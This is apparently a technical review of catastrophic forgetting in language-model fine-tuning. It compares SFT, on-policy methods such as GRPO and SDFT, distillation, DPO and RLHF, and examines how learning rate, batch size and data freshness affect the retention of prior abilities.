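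Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough ceiling on how far a weight can move. The actual distance is smaller because successive steps partly cancel. If their directions were random, the distance would grow only with the square root of the number of steps, so many small steps would move a weight less than a few large ones with the same total length. In the 1B example, Joshi and colleagues divided the rate by five and took eight times as many steps. That raises the ceiling by a factor of 1.6, but if the directions were random, the distance would fall to 0.57 of its previous value.

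Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested this by training four 1B-parameter base models on conversation data at a range of learning rates. They compared checkpoints with the same training loss, so that the models had learned the same amount. The models trained at higher rates did worse on six benchmarks of general abilities. Their activations had also changed more, as measured by the angle between the main directions of variation before and after training.

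Their explanation is that as a single step gets longer, the angle grows roughly in proportion, but each extra bit of length lowers the loss by less because the loss curve bends upward. If a step of length $s$ lowers the loss by $s - s^2/2$, for example, a step of 0.2 lowers it by 0.18, so the model moves 1.11 units per unit of improvement. A step of 1 lowers it by 0.5, so the model moves 2 units per unit of improvement. The model taking long steps therefore moves 80% more to reach the same loss.

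Training with smaller steps takes more computing time. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained very small models (6M parameters) on English to a set loss, then on Spanish to another. Lower learning rates in the Spanish stage caused less forgetting of English, with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low enough, halving it again only doubled the number of steps. Mixing text sampled from the starting model into the training batches let them use a high rate without the usual forgetting. Some forgetting was unrelated to step size. A model already trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little spare capacity and couldn't learn Spanish well without getting worse at English.

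*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a smaller role for the learning rate. In its SFT runs, a higher rate moved the model away from the starting model faster, but a lower rate would eventually reach the same distance with more steps. This needn't conflict with Rofin and colleagues' result, since a low-rate run may have learned more by the time it has moved as far. But it means that a low rate gives no protection if training continues indefinitely.

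Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, derive a bound that allows for both effects. Suppose training has to improve the model's predictions of new-domain text by a fixed amount $\Delta$. Under their assumptions, its predictions of general text get worse by at most

$$k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Only the second term shrinks with the step size, so the bound leaves room for some forgetting however small the steps are. The second term also grows with the square of $\Delta$, which suggests that step size matters most when the model has a lot to learn. This is only an upper bound, though, and a model could forget much less.

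Their experiments mostly support it. They trained models on MedCalc, where the task is to calculate clinical scores from patient notes, and on ESCI, where the task is to judge how well a product matches a shopping query. A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ generally gave about the same accuracy on the new task as higher rates, with smaller losses in instruction following, school mathematics and programming. In some cases, some of the losses remained, and in others, accuracy on the new task was noticeably lower than at higher rates.

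According to a second theorem, the largest safe step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hard tokens (those to which the model gives a low probability) per example. Four times as many hard tokens would therefore require steps half as long. This fits a result on ESCI, where a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ did about as well as $10^{-6}$ when the training answers contained only the label, but not when they also contained reasoning.

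These numbers don't carry over well between studies. Lin and colleagues consider a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ relatively large, while Joshi and colleagues got good retention at $10^{-5}$ and sometimes at $3\times10^{-5}$. The models, batch sizes and example answers all differ, so there is no single learning rate below which SFT is safe.

### Choosing settings by new-task accuracy

People usually try several learning rates and keep the one with the best accuracy on the new task. This works badly when accuracy levels off but forgetting keeps growing. Joshi and colleagues found an example with Qwen 2.5 7B on tool use. SFT reached 67.35% accuracy with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 64, and 66.32% with a rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16. The difference is one question on a 97-question test, but the second model kept 9.27 points more of its prior abilities.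 On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, the second model scored 69.9% and the first scored 40.1%.

Joshi and colleagues then ran a full sweep on three new tasks:

- the chemistry questions that Shenfeld and colleagues also used
- tool use
- multiple-choice questions from the Multistate Bar Examination, a US legal licensing exam

The experiments measured prior abilities in nine categories: programming, instruction following, factuality, general knowledge, common sense, pronoun resolution, competition mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmful requests. The SFT runs covered all 21 combinations of seven learning rates and three batch sizes, and each run made two passes over the data.

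They choose the settings that maximize gain minus drop on validation questions, then report results on separate test questions. Tool use has too few questions to split, so they choose and report on the same 97. They also try fixing an acceptable drop and choosing the settings with the largest gain within that limit. Both rules require measuring prior abilities during tuning, which researchers often don't do. Another weakness of gain minus drop is that the drop is averaged over nine categories, so an 18-point loss in one of them counts for only 2 points.

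On chemistry, choosing by new-task accuracy alone would have raised SFT's gain by 2.2 points and its drop in prior abilities by 7.1. On the other two tasks, both rules led to the same SFT configuration. So ignoring prior abilities doesn't always increase forgetting, but we can't tell from the new-task results when it will. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor how far the weights had moved distinguished the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others.

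Two shortcuts reduce the work of measuring everything for 21 configurations. The first is to use fewer benchmarks. Most prior abilities rose and fell together across configurations, and three benchmarks (MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest) were enough to pick the same settings as all nine. The second is a binary search that starts with the smallest batch size and lowers the learning rate whenever the drop exceeds 2 points. It needed four configurations instead of 21. It found the best configuration on chemistry and tool use, and came within 2.72 points of the best gain minus drop on the bar exam.

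The search starts with small batches because, at learning rates too low to cause catastrophic forgetting, models trained with a batch size of 16 generally learned at least as much as those trained with larger batches, without forgetting more. Training longer was less useful. A third pass over the chemistry data at a low learning rate raised accuracy slightly, but it remained below the accuracy reached in two passes at a higher rate.

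### Rerunning the comparison with GRPO

The most direct evidence about RL comes from Joshi and colleagues, who reran four of Chen and colleagues' experiments. In the table below, "original SFT" uses the learning rate from Chen and colleagues' released training script and a batch size of 128. "Retuned SFT" changes only the learning rate and batch size. Each cell gives the gain, then the drop.

| Model and new task | Original SFT | Retuned SFT | GRPO |
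|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

Retuning SFT removes GRPO's retention advantage for the 8B model on MMLU. Retuned SFT matches GRPO's gain and slightly improves prior abilities. It also learns more than the original SFT did, so the original settings were worse for both learning and retention. On IFEval, the 8B model forgets about equally little with either method, but GRPO learns 3 points more. With the 1B model, GRPO learns more and forgets less than SFT on MMLU. On IFEval, it learns 3 points less but forgets almost nothing.

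Retuning SFT therefore removes most of the forgetting in all four experiments, but it removes GRPO's advantage in only one. GRPO still has the higher gain minus drop in the other three, though by only 0.6 points for the 1B model on IFEval. The comparison may favor SFT, because Joshi and colleagues searched for better SFT settings but ran GRPO as close to the original settings as they could establish, and GRPO might also have improved with tuning.

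The appendix to Chen and colleagues' paper gives a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for the larger models, but Joshi and colleagues report that the released script uses $5\times10^{-5}$. Chen and colleagues probably used the script's rate, because at that rate the 8B model lost 25.9 points after training on IFEval, close to the 27.8 they published. At $5\times10^{-6}$, with smaller batches and so more steps, it lost 1.6.

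Chen and colleagues tested whether a lower rate would help by training on the model's own earlier answers at $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, for two and ten passes over the data. The lower rate reduced forgetting but never reached the new-task accuracy of the higher one, and they concluded that SFT typically needs a high rate to do well. But the two rates differ by a factor of ten, and Joshi and colleagues' retuned runs for the 1B model used a rate between them, $2\times10^{-5}$, with a batch size of 16. On IFEval, this kept nearly all of the original gain. The retuned runs learned from a 70B model's answers rather than the model's own, so both results may be right for their own data.

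### On-policy training at high learning rates

If on-policy data were what protects prior abilities, on-policy training should still preserve them at higher learning rates. Joshi and colleagues tested this with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a 2026 method that learns from example answers without copying them directly. The model, as student, writes its own answer to a prompt, so the training text is on-policy. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, is given both the prompt and the example answer, and computes next-token probabilities at each position in the student's answer. Training reduces KL(teacher‖student) at every token.

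At the highest learning rate, SDFT and SFT both lost between 20 and 49 points on benchmarks that require free-form answers, depending on the task. SDFT tolerated a wider range of learning rates than SFT before its losses became catastrophic, and above that range it usually lost less. The table compares the two methods at the settings that maximized gain minus drop. The last column gives each method's largest gain with a drop of at most 3 points.

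| New task | Method | Gain | Drop | Gain within a 3-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 18.5 |

SDFT and SFT did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, SDFT learned more and forgot about half as much. When the drop in prior abilities was limited to 3 points, it learned two and a half times as much as SFT. Much of SFT's extra loss was in mathematics, where it fell by about 19 points and SDFT fell by 2. The pattern held in a 14B model, where SDFT gained about 5 points more than SFT on the bar exam and lost 3.0 points of prior abilities, compared with 5.3 for SFT. Tuning therefore doesn't always bring SFT level with SDFT, and the bar exam results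 are decent evidence that on-policy training itself sometimes helps.

It's unclear what makes the bar exam different. It had the smallest training set, with 1,501 examples, so two passes at a batch size of 16 gave only 188 steps, compared with about 506 for tool use. Perhaps SFT needed a high rate because it had so few steps. If so, more passes at a lower rate might help, but Joshi and colleagues report the effect of a third pass only for chemistry. Another possible reason is that many of the test questions are rewordings of training questions, so part of the task is memorizing facts, which may require larger changes to the model.

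Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of on-policy data more cleanly. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a stronger teacher's probabilities for each next token. This let them change one thing at a time:

- who wrote the text on which the two models were compared, the student (on-policy) or the teacher (off-policy)
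- whether training reduced KL(teacher‖student) or KL(student‖teacher)
- whether the learning rate was $10^{-5}$ or $5\times10^{-5}$

The students were 1B Llama models. The teachers were 8B Llama models first trained on each of three tasks: medical questions, science questions and Countdown arithmetic. The researchers trained every student for 150 steps, with three random seeds per combination, and measured its prior abilities on seven other benchmarks.

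At the lower rate, the average score on those benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Both results held whether the student or the teacher wrote the text, and for both directions of KL. Students trained to reduce KL(teacher‖student) reached 71–73% on the new tasks at either rate, so the higher rate gave them almost no extra accuracy. In a finer sweep on Countdown, from $10^{-5}$ to $6\times10^{-5}$, forgetting increased steadily with the rate for both data sources. At the same rate, off-policy training nearly always caused slightly less forgetting.

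Piskorz and colleagues checked whether the link between learning rate and forgetting depended on gradient clipping, which shrinks unusually large gradients and was active throughout their main runs. Without clipping, training on KL(student‖teacher) became unstable and learned much less, but forgetting still depended mainly on the learning rate. They suggest this is because Adam rescales a sudden large gradient and then takes smaller steps for a while, so the spike can disrupt learning without moving the weights very far.

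They also repeated the comparison on mathematics problems with longer answers, averaging 622 tokens. All four combinations kept their average of about 41.4% on the other benchmarks at the lower learning rate, but fell to between 33.7% and 35.9% at the higher one. There was only one run per combination, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A bigger limitation is that no student in the study had more than 1.5B parameters.

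### Learning rates in RL itself

SDFT and distillation have no reward, so this report doesn't count them as RL. In both, a teacher supplies a target for every token, whereas GRPO has only one score for the whole answer. The two studies show that on-policy data isn't enough to prevent forgetting at a high learning rate, and that SFT can often avoid forgetting at a low one. They don't show that GRPO would forget at a high learning rate.

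Adam rescales GRPO's gradients as it does SFT's, so a high learning rate should produce large steps under either method. But a model's own answers contain few tokens to which it assigns low probability, and by Lin and colleagues' second theorem this should make larger steps safe. SDFT's wider range of tolerable learning rates fits that argument, but Piskorz and colleagues' results do not support it.

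High learning rates tend to make GRPO too unstable for a fair comparison with SFT. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on the same mathematics problems, using the 7B OLMo 2 model. They kept the schedule, batch sizes and number of questions the same where they could, but couldn't match the learning rate. GRPO worked most reliably at around $10^{-6}$, while SFT needed about $5\times10^{-5}$. When they raised GRPO's rate and constrained its updates more tightly, training remained unstable and the model ended up worse than it started.

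In Rajani and colleagues' study, SFT damaged general knowledge more than RL did, but its learning rate was 50 times as high, which they call an important confound. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, a fivefold difference in learning rate was enough to separate almost no forgetting from a drop of more than 11 points.

This suggests that some of RL's advantage comes from how people choose learning rates. Someone who tunes only for new-task accuracy will choose a low rate for GRPO, because GRPO visibly fails at high rates, and may well choose a high rate for SFT, because the damage appears only on benchmarks they don't check. RL would then be safer for people who don't measure prior abilities, even if on-policy data contributed nothing.

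Learning rate and batch size probably don't explain the whole difference, because SFT still had the worse trade-off when Shenfeld and colleagues swept dozens of settings for both methods. In Joshi and colleagues' chemistry runs, SFT also forgot a lot to gain its last few points of accuracy, but it learned a lot before then. Their 7B model gained 34.6 points while losing 1.4. They didn't run RL on that task, so nobody knows whether it would have done better.

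Shenfeld and colleagues' sweep also doesn't show how sensitive RL is to the learning rate. Their curves leave out models that fell well below each method's frontier, so a GRPO run that forgot badly at a high learning rate would not appear. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to report a text model's forgetting under GRPO or PPO separately for each learning rate. Joshi and colleagues list RL with verifiable rewards among the methods that still need this kind of test.

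The nearest substitute is a 2026 study of models that process images as well as text, *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models*. It varied the learning rate and the length of training for both GRPO and SFT on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small labeled photographs. Models trained with GRPO forgot very little at any setting. With SFT, forgetting depended heavily on the settings and became catastrophic at high learning rates. This is the best evidence that RL is less sensitive to its learning rate. But labeling everyday objects is easy for such models, so GRPO may have had little to change. Luo and colleagues chose recent tasks that were less familiar to their vision-language model, and the model still forgot catastrophically when RL trained it on one task after another.

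## Training on data the model did not just generate

Even after tuning, SFT didn't always do as well as on-policy training, so the learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation for RL's retention advantage. Both Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues credit the data: RL trains on answers that the model has only just written. If they are right, RL should lose some of its advantage when it trains on older answers, and SFT should forget less when its examples are fresher. A lot of practical training falls between the extremes in this table:

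| Who wrote the answers | Typical use |
|---|---|
| The current model, just before the update | GRPO with one update per batch |
| The same model a few updates ago | GRPO with reused batches or asynchronous sampling |
| The same model at the start of the current pass over the data | Iterative-SFT |
| The starting model | Self-SFT |
| Another model or a person | Ordinary SFT |

One reason for doubt is that Piskorz and colleagues found that who wrote the training text made little difference at a fixed learning rate. However, they studied distillation, which has no reward.

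### How RL drifts off-policy

Generating answers is the slow part of RL, so many systems make several updates from each batch. The GRPO runs in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, for example, sampled answers to 512 prompts at a time and made four updates, each using the answers to 128 of those prompts. By the fourth update, the model had changed three times since it generated the answers.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) compared one GRPO update per batch with four, on the chemistry questions that Shenfeld and colleagues used. With settings chosen for all their tasks together, an 8B Qwen model reached 63.4% after five hours with one update per batch and 74.5% with four. Choosing settings for chemistry alone raised the one-update result to 71.6%, so most of the gap came from the settings.

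In asynchronous systems, some machines keep writing answers while others update the weights, so an answer can be out of date by the time it is used for training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates weight changes that may happen while the model is still writing an answer from those that may happen while the finished answer waits in a queue. Long answers are especially likely to be out of date. In *DORA* (2026), the median length was 1,495 tokens for answers one update old and 1,015 for fresh ones.

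Even a fresh answer can be slightly off-policy, because the software that generates it and the software that trains the model may assign it different probabilities. Hübotter and colleagues correct for this separately.

### Importance ratios and clipping

The usual correction for old samples is the importance ratio. For the token $y_t$ of an answer it is

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

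where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answer and $\pi_\theta$ is the model now. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the model wrote it and has 0.25 now. It appears at that point in 20% of the stored answers, but the current model would choose it 25% of the time. Its ratio of 1.25 makes up the difference, since 0.20 × 1.25 = 0.25.

The exact correction for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, which quickly becomes unusable. If each of 1,000 tokens has become just 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000. Most systems therefore weight each token by its own ratio only. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, prove that the error from this shortcut is at most proportional to

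$$e^{D} - 1, \qquad D = \sum_t |\ln w_t|.$$

In the example, $D$ is about 10, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. If each token's probability had changed by only 0.01%, $D$ would be 0.1 and the factor would be 0.105. The shortcut is safe when the model has barely changed since it wrote the answer.

PPO and GRPO also clip the ratio. Each token contributes

$$\min\big(w_t A,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

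to the quantity that training maximizes, where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. Take the token with a ratio of 1.25, in an answer with an advantage of +1.22. The two terms are 1.525 and 1.464, so the minimum is the clipped one. A small change in the weights doesn't alter that value, so the token has no gradient and this batch stops making it more likely. If the advantage were −0.82, the terms would be −1.025 and −0.984. The minimum is now the unclipped one, and training keeps lowering the token's probability. Clipping stops a batch from pushing a token further in the direction it has already moved, but still lets the batch reverse that movement.

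Neither correction involves the starting model. When the system samples a new batch, the current model becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and every ratio returns to 1. Ten batches that each raise a token's probability by 20% would multiply it by about 6. So clipping restrains the change made on each batch, but it doesn't stop the model from drifting over a long run. Clipping also isn't necessary for retention. Chen and colleagues updated the model only once per batch, immediately after sampling, so clipping never took effect in their GRPO runs.

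### On-policy data or negative examples?

RL differs from SFT in another way that might protect prior abilities. GRPO lowers the probability of wrong answers, while SFT only raises the probability of its examples. Shenfeld and colleagues separated this from the effect of on-policy data by comparing four methods:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
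| **Off-policy** | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE is REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0. SimPO is a preference method, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. Here the better answer $y_w$ came from the SFT data and the worse one $y_l$ was a wrong answer from an external model. The loss was

$$-\ln \sigma\big(\ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - 1\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

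which falls as the correct answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong one.

In the chemistry experiment with the 3B Qwen model, 1–0 REINFORCE, which is on-policy but uses no negative examples, had about the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which is off-policy but uses negative examples, had about the same trade-off as SFT. The two on-policy methods also reached the same accuracy as the off-policy methods with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. Negative examples were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for retention. This is good evidence that on-policy data matters, but it comes from one task and one model, and SimPO was the only off-policy method tested with negative examples.

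Chen and colleagues also ran REINFORCE on their two larger models, with less uniform results. After training on MMLU or Countdown, neither model lost any prior ability on average. After training on IFEval, the Llama model gained 17.8 points and lost 7.7, whereas with GRPO it gained 18.4 and lost 3.4. The Qwen model gained 5.7 points and lost 2.9, compared with 17.0 and 0.2 with GRPO. On IFEval, on-policy data alone didn't protect these two models as well as GRPO did. The Qwen model may have forgotten more with REINFORCE than it would have with SFT for the same gain, but we can't tell because the SFT run gained 24.2 points.

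Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study online off-policy algorithms, which keep collecting new samples but also train on older ones. Some of their RL runs made two updates per batch, so the second update used answers from a slightly older version of the model, but they don't report those runs separately. Their four-way test compares on-policy with offline training, so it doesn't show how much models forget under methods in between.

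A different preference method gives a result that doesn't fit the simple account. *CapTrack* compared direct preference optimization (DPO) with SFT on instruction data under matched training conditions, and DPO caused substantially less forgetting. DPO also learns from fixed pairs, but its loss includes the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \left[\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

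*MetaGDPO* (2025) argues that the reference model in a loss of this kind acts as an anchor, which SFT lacks. This might explain why DPO retained more than SimPO, though neither Shenfeld and colleagues nor *CapTrack* tested both methods on the same pairs. The anchor is fairly weak, because the two $\pi_0$ terms are constants for a given pair. They only affect when training on that pair stops changing the model, and they don't directly limit changes to other answers. Methods trained under the same conditions can also improve by different amounts, so DPO may have forgotten less because it learned less.

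### Supervised training on fresher answers

If fresh data protects prior abilities, it should do so in SFT too. Chen and colleagues tested this with three sources of training answers. Self-SFT used the starting model's own correct answers for two passes. In Iterative-SFT, the current model generated new answers at the start of each pass. The third source was the answers that GRPO had sampled during its own training.

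Self-SFT wasn't enough. These are the drops in prior abilities for the two smaller models:

| Starting model | New task | Self-SFT | SFT on a 70B model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | IFEval | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B | MMLU | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B | Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | IFEval | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | MMLU | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
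| Qwen 1.5B | Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

Using the model's own answers helped on IFEval, but on MMLU it did more damage than using another model's.

Iterative-SFT did much better. The researchers tested it on IFEval and MMLU with the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models, training until new-task accuracy matched that of ordinary SFT. It reached similar or higher accuracy with little or no forgetting. SFT on GRPO's samples also came close to GRPO, with slightly smaller gains and larger drops. Both are exceptions of type (b), in which better data brings SFT close to RL, but the second saves little effort in practice because it requires an RL run first.

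Iterative-SFT and Self-SFT both begin with a pass over the starting model's correct answers, so it's surprising that they differ so much. If the other settings were the same, the difference must come from the next stage, when Self-SFT trained on the same answers again and Iterative-SFT trained on new ones. The new answers were closer to what the model would now write, but the model also hadn't trained on them before. Self-SFT may have forgotten more simply because it repeated its examples. Training for a single pass on twice as many answers from the starting model could test this. The learning rate also matters, since Self-SFT forgot less at a tenth of the rate.

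Iterative-SFT is also close to RL. It differs from 1–0 REINFORCE mainly in that the model generates new answers once per pass over the prompts instead of at every update. With one answer per prompt, a pass over the MMLU training prompts takes about 94 updates. So answers can apparently be dozens of updates old without causing much forgetting, at least when training uses no wrong answers.

SFT came even closer to GRPO in a programming experiment by Hübotter and colleagues. They trained an 8B Qwen model on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, and measured prior abilities with IFEval, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and two chat tests from ArenaHard. For SFT, the starting model wrote answers after seeing feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution from another attempt, and the researchers kept the successful ones as training examples. In a third method, SDPO, the model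 wrote answers without feedback, and the model with feedback then graded each token. The last four columns show the change on each test.

| Training | Gain | Drop | IFEval | Hard chat prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.8 | 2.1 | −0.2 | −2.8 | −4.8 | −0.6 |
| GRPO | 13.3 | 1.7 | −1.7 | −2.0 | −2.9 | −0.2 |
| SDPO | 20.9 | 1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 | −2.6 | +0.4 |

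Hübotter and colleagues present this as evidence that on-policy methods forget less. SDPO has the best result, but SFT and GRPO are nearly tied. SFT gained 1.5 points more than GRPO and lost 0.4 points more. GRPO lost more in instruction following, and SFT lost more in creative writing. Both drops are small, so this is another type (b) exception.

GRPO's data may not have been fully on-policy. The standard version of GRPO in Hübotter and colleagues' paper makes four updates per batch, and their test of forgetting doesn't include the one-update version. SDPO's advantage may not come from fresh data either. The settings for this test list a batch of 32 questions and a minibatch size of one, which would mean 32 updates per batch.

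### Does it help if the teacher resembles the student?

The starting model's answers after feedback are off-policy, but they probably still resemble what it would write without help, while a stronger model's answers may not. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* includes a rough test of this, in which a 14B Qwen model and a 12B Gemma model learned from the same 40,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-32B. On 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, the Gemma student got worse at every one, while the Qwen student got worse at ten and better at four.

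In averages of the published scores, the Qwen student gained 26.4 points in mathematics and lost 16.0 elsewhere, while the Gemma student gained only 2.4 and lost 26.0. The Gemma student therefore forgot more even though it learned less. The study suggests that the Qwen teacher used strategies the Qwen student already favored. If so, imitating them would disturb the Qwen student less.

That is plausible, but the students differed in other ways. The Gemma model was already instruction-tuned and the Qwen model was not, so Gemma's scores on some tests had more room to fall. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, Gemma fell from 52.3 to 1.6, while Qwen started at only 11.8. Leaving out CoQA reduces the difference between their average drops from 10.0 points to 7.7.

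Some of these losses also look like failures to answer in the required form. Both students scored zero on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test on which guessing would score about half. They also scored zero on a set of science questions where each answer was limited to 4,096 tokens, a limit that long reasoning could easily exceed.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. The Llama students forgot more than the Qwen students in five of the six comparisons between models of similar size, even though the teacher was a 70B Llama model and the Llama students should therefore have forgotten less.

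Model family may be a poor measure of how similar a student is to its teacher. After SFT on MMLU, KL(start‖new) was 48.4 for the 1B Llama student and 9.2 for the 1.5B Qwen student. The Llama teacher's answers may therefore have been closer to what the small Qwen model would have written. A better test would measure the probability each student assigns to the teacher's answers before training and check whether it predicts forgetting. This would also connect to Lin and colleagues' result about hard tokens, since answers with low probability under the student should contain more of them.

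With the same teacher, a student can also forget much more at some training settings than at others. In the MMLU runs by Joshi and colleagues, an 8B Llama student trained with a 70B Llama teacher forgot a lot at the original settings but nothing on average at the retuned ones.

### Stale samples and demonstrations in RL

Most of the evidence on RL with old samples concerns how well the model learns the new task. *GAC* (2026) trained models with GRPO on answers of different ages and tested them on reasoning benchmarks. Accuracy fell substantially at a staleness of 16, and training collapsed at 32. A method that adjusts the gradients prevented the collapse and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

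*DORA* looked at a much shorter delay. Fresh answers were correct 58.9% of the time and answers one update old 55.6%, but the difference was under 0.6 points among problems of similar difficulty. The older answers came more often from hard problems, which need longer answers that are more likely to be unfinished when the weights change. Slightly old answers are therefore about as accurate as fresh ones on comparable problems, but this comparison doesn't measure how training on them affects the model's other abilities.

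*GAC* measured only reasoning accuracy, and Li and colleagues tested mathematics and question answering with search, the same kinds of task their models trained on. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* uses a "Prefix Forgetting Score", but that score tracks changes in the probability of tokens already written in an answer, and the paper's benchmarks are all in mathematics. None of these results show whether stale data weakens RL's retention advantage.

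Chen and colleagues suggest that asynchronous sampling might preserve prior abilities more efficiently, which fits their Iterative-SFT results. But GRPO also learns from wrong answers, so it may respond differently to old data. The most useful test would use a moderate staleness, such as 4 or 8, where GRPO might still learn the task and researchers could check whether it forgets more than a run on fresh data with the same gain. At a staleness of 32, a GRPO run that has collapsed has no gain to match with SFT.

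Mixing demonstrations into RL brings it closer to SFT. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) introduced LUFFY, which adds an expert's answer to the model's own. In the version that *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes, each prompt has seven answers from the model and one demonstration, rewards are normalized across all eight, and there is no KL penalty.

If the demonstration is right and the model's seven answers are all wrong, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The demonstration then gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong answer gets about −0.38, before any importance weighting. If six of the model's seven answers were also right, the demonstration's advantage would be only about +0.38. LUFFY therefore relies most on the demonstration for prompts the model can't yet answer, where ordinary GRPO would provide no learning signal.

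Training on data the model did not just generate helps it learn. LUFFY raised a 1.5B Qwen mathematics model to an average of 38.0% on six competition benchmarks, compared with 30.0% for on-policy RL and 31.9% for SFT. Those scores don't measure the model's other abilities. *GFT* provides some indirect evidence about retention, using a method that adds group-based advantages to imitation learning. After training on a new domain with this method, the model kept about as much prior ability as it did with GRPO, and its score on the science part of MMLU improved.

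## Preference rewards, long training and the KL penalty

The studies that showed RL preserves prior abilities better than supervised fine-tuning used rewards that a program can check. In 2022, two teams used RL to train models on human preferences instead, and both found that this could damage prior abilities.

### The alignment tax

In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. RL then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They started with SFT on answers written by human contractors, then ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers.

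People preferred the PPO model's answers to those of a model trained with SFT alone. But on several benchmarks the PPO model did worse than the original GPT-3, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". The table gives scores for the largest model (175B parameters) when the prompt includes a few worked examples. The last column shows results for a version of PPO that also trains on GPT-3's original training text.

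| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC (a conversation about a passage) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic from a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

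PPO didn't lower accuracy on every task. Accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive stayed at 94.4%, and accuracy at judging whether one statement follows from another rose from 61.4% to 71.1%.

PPO lost more than SFT on four of the five benchmarks in the table, which looks like an exception to RL's retention advantage, although the comparison isn't matched. PPO improved more on the new task, as judged by human preference, so it might be expected to forget more. Its scores also include the effects of a different SFT stage. The model in the SFT column made 16 passes over the contractors' answers, while PPO started from a model that had made two passes with some original training text mixed in. Still, the SFT model lost only 3.9 points on SQuADv2 after 16 passes, while PPO ended up 17.8 points below GPT-3, so RL probably caused most of that drop.

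Some of the damage may be a change in how the model writes. The three passage benchmarks score an answer by how many words it shares with a short reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44", the answer "25 to 44 years old" gets 0.75 instead of 1 by plain word overlap. A reward model trained on human preferences could easily favor fuller answers like this.

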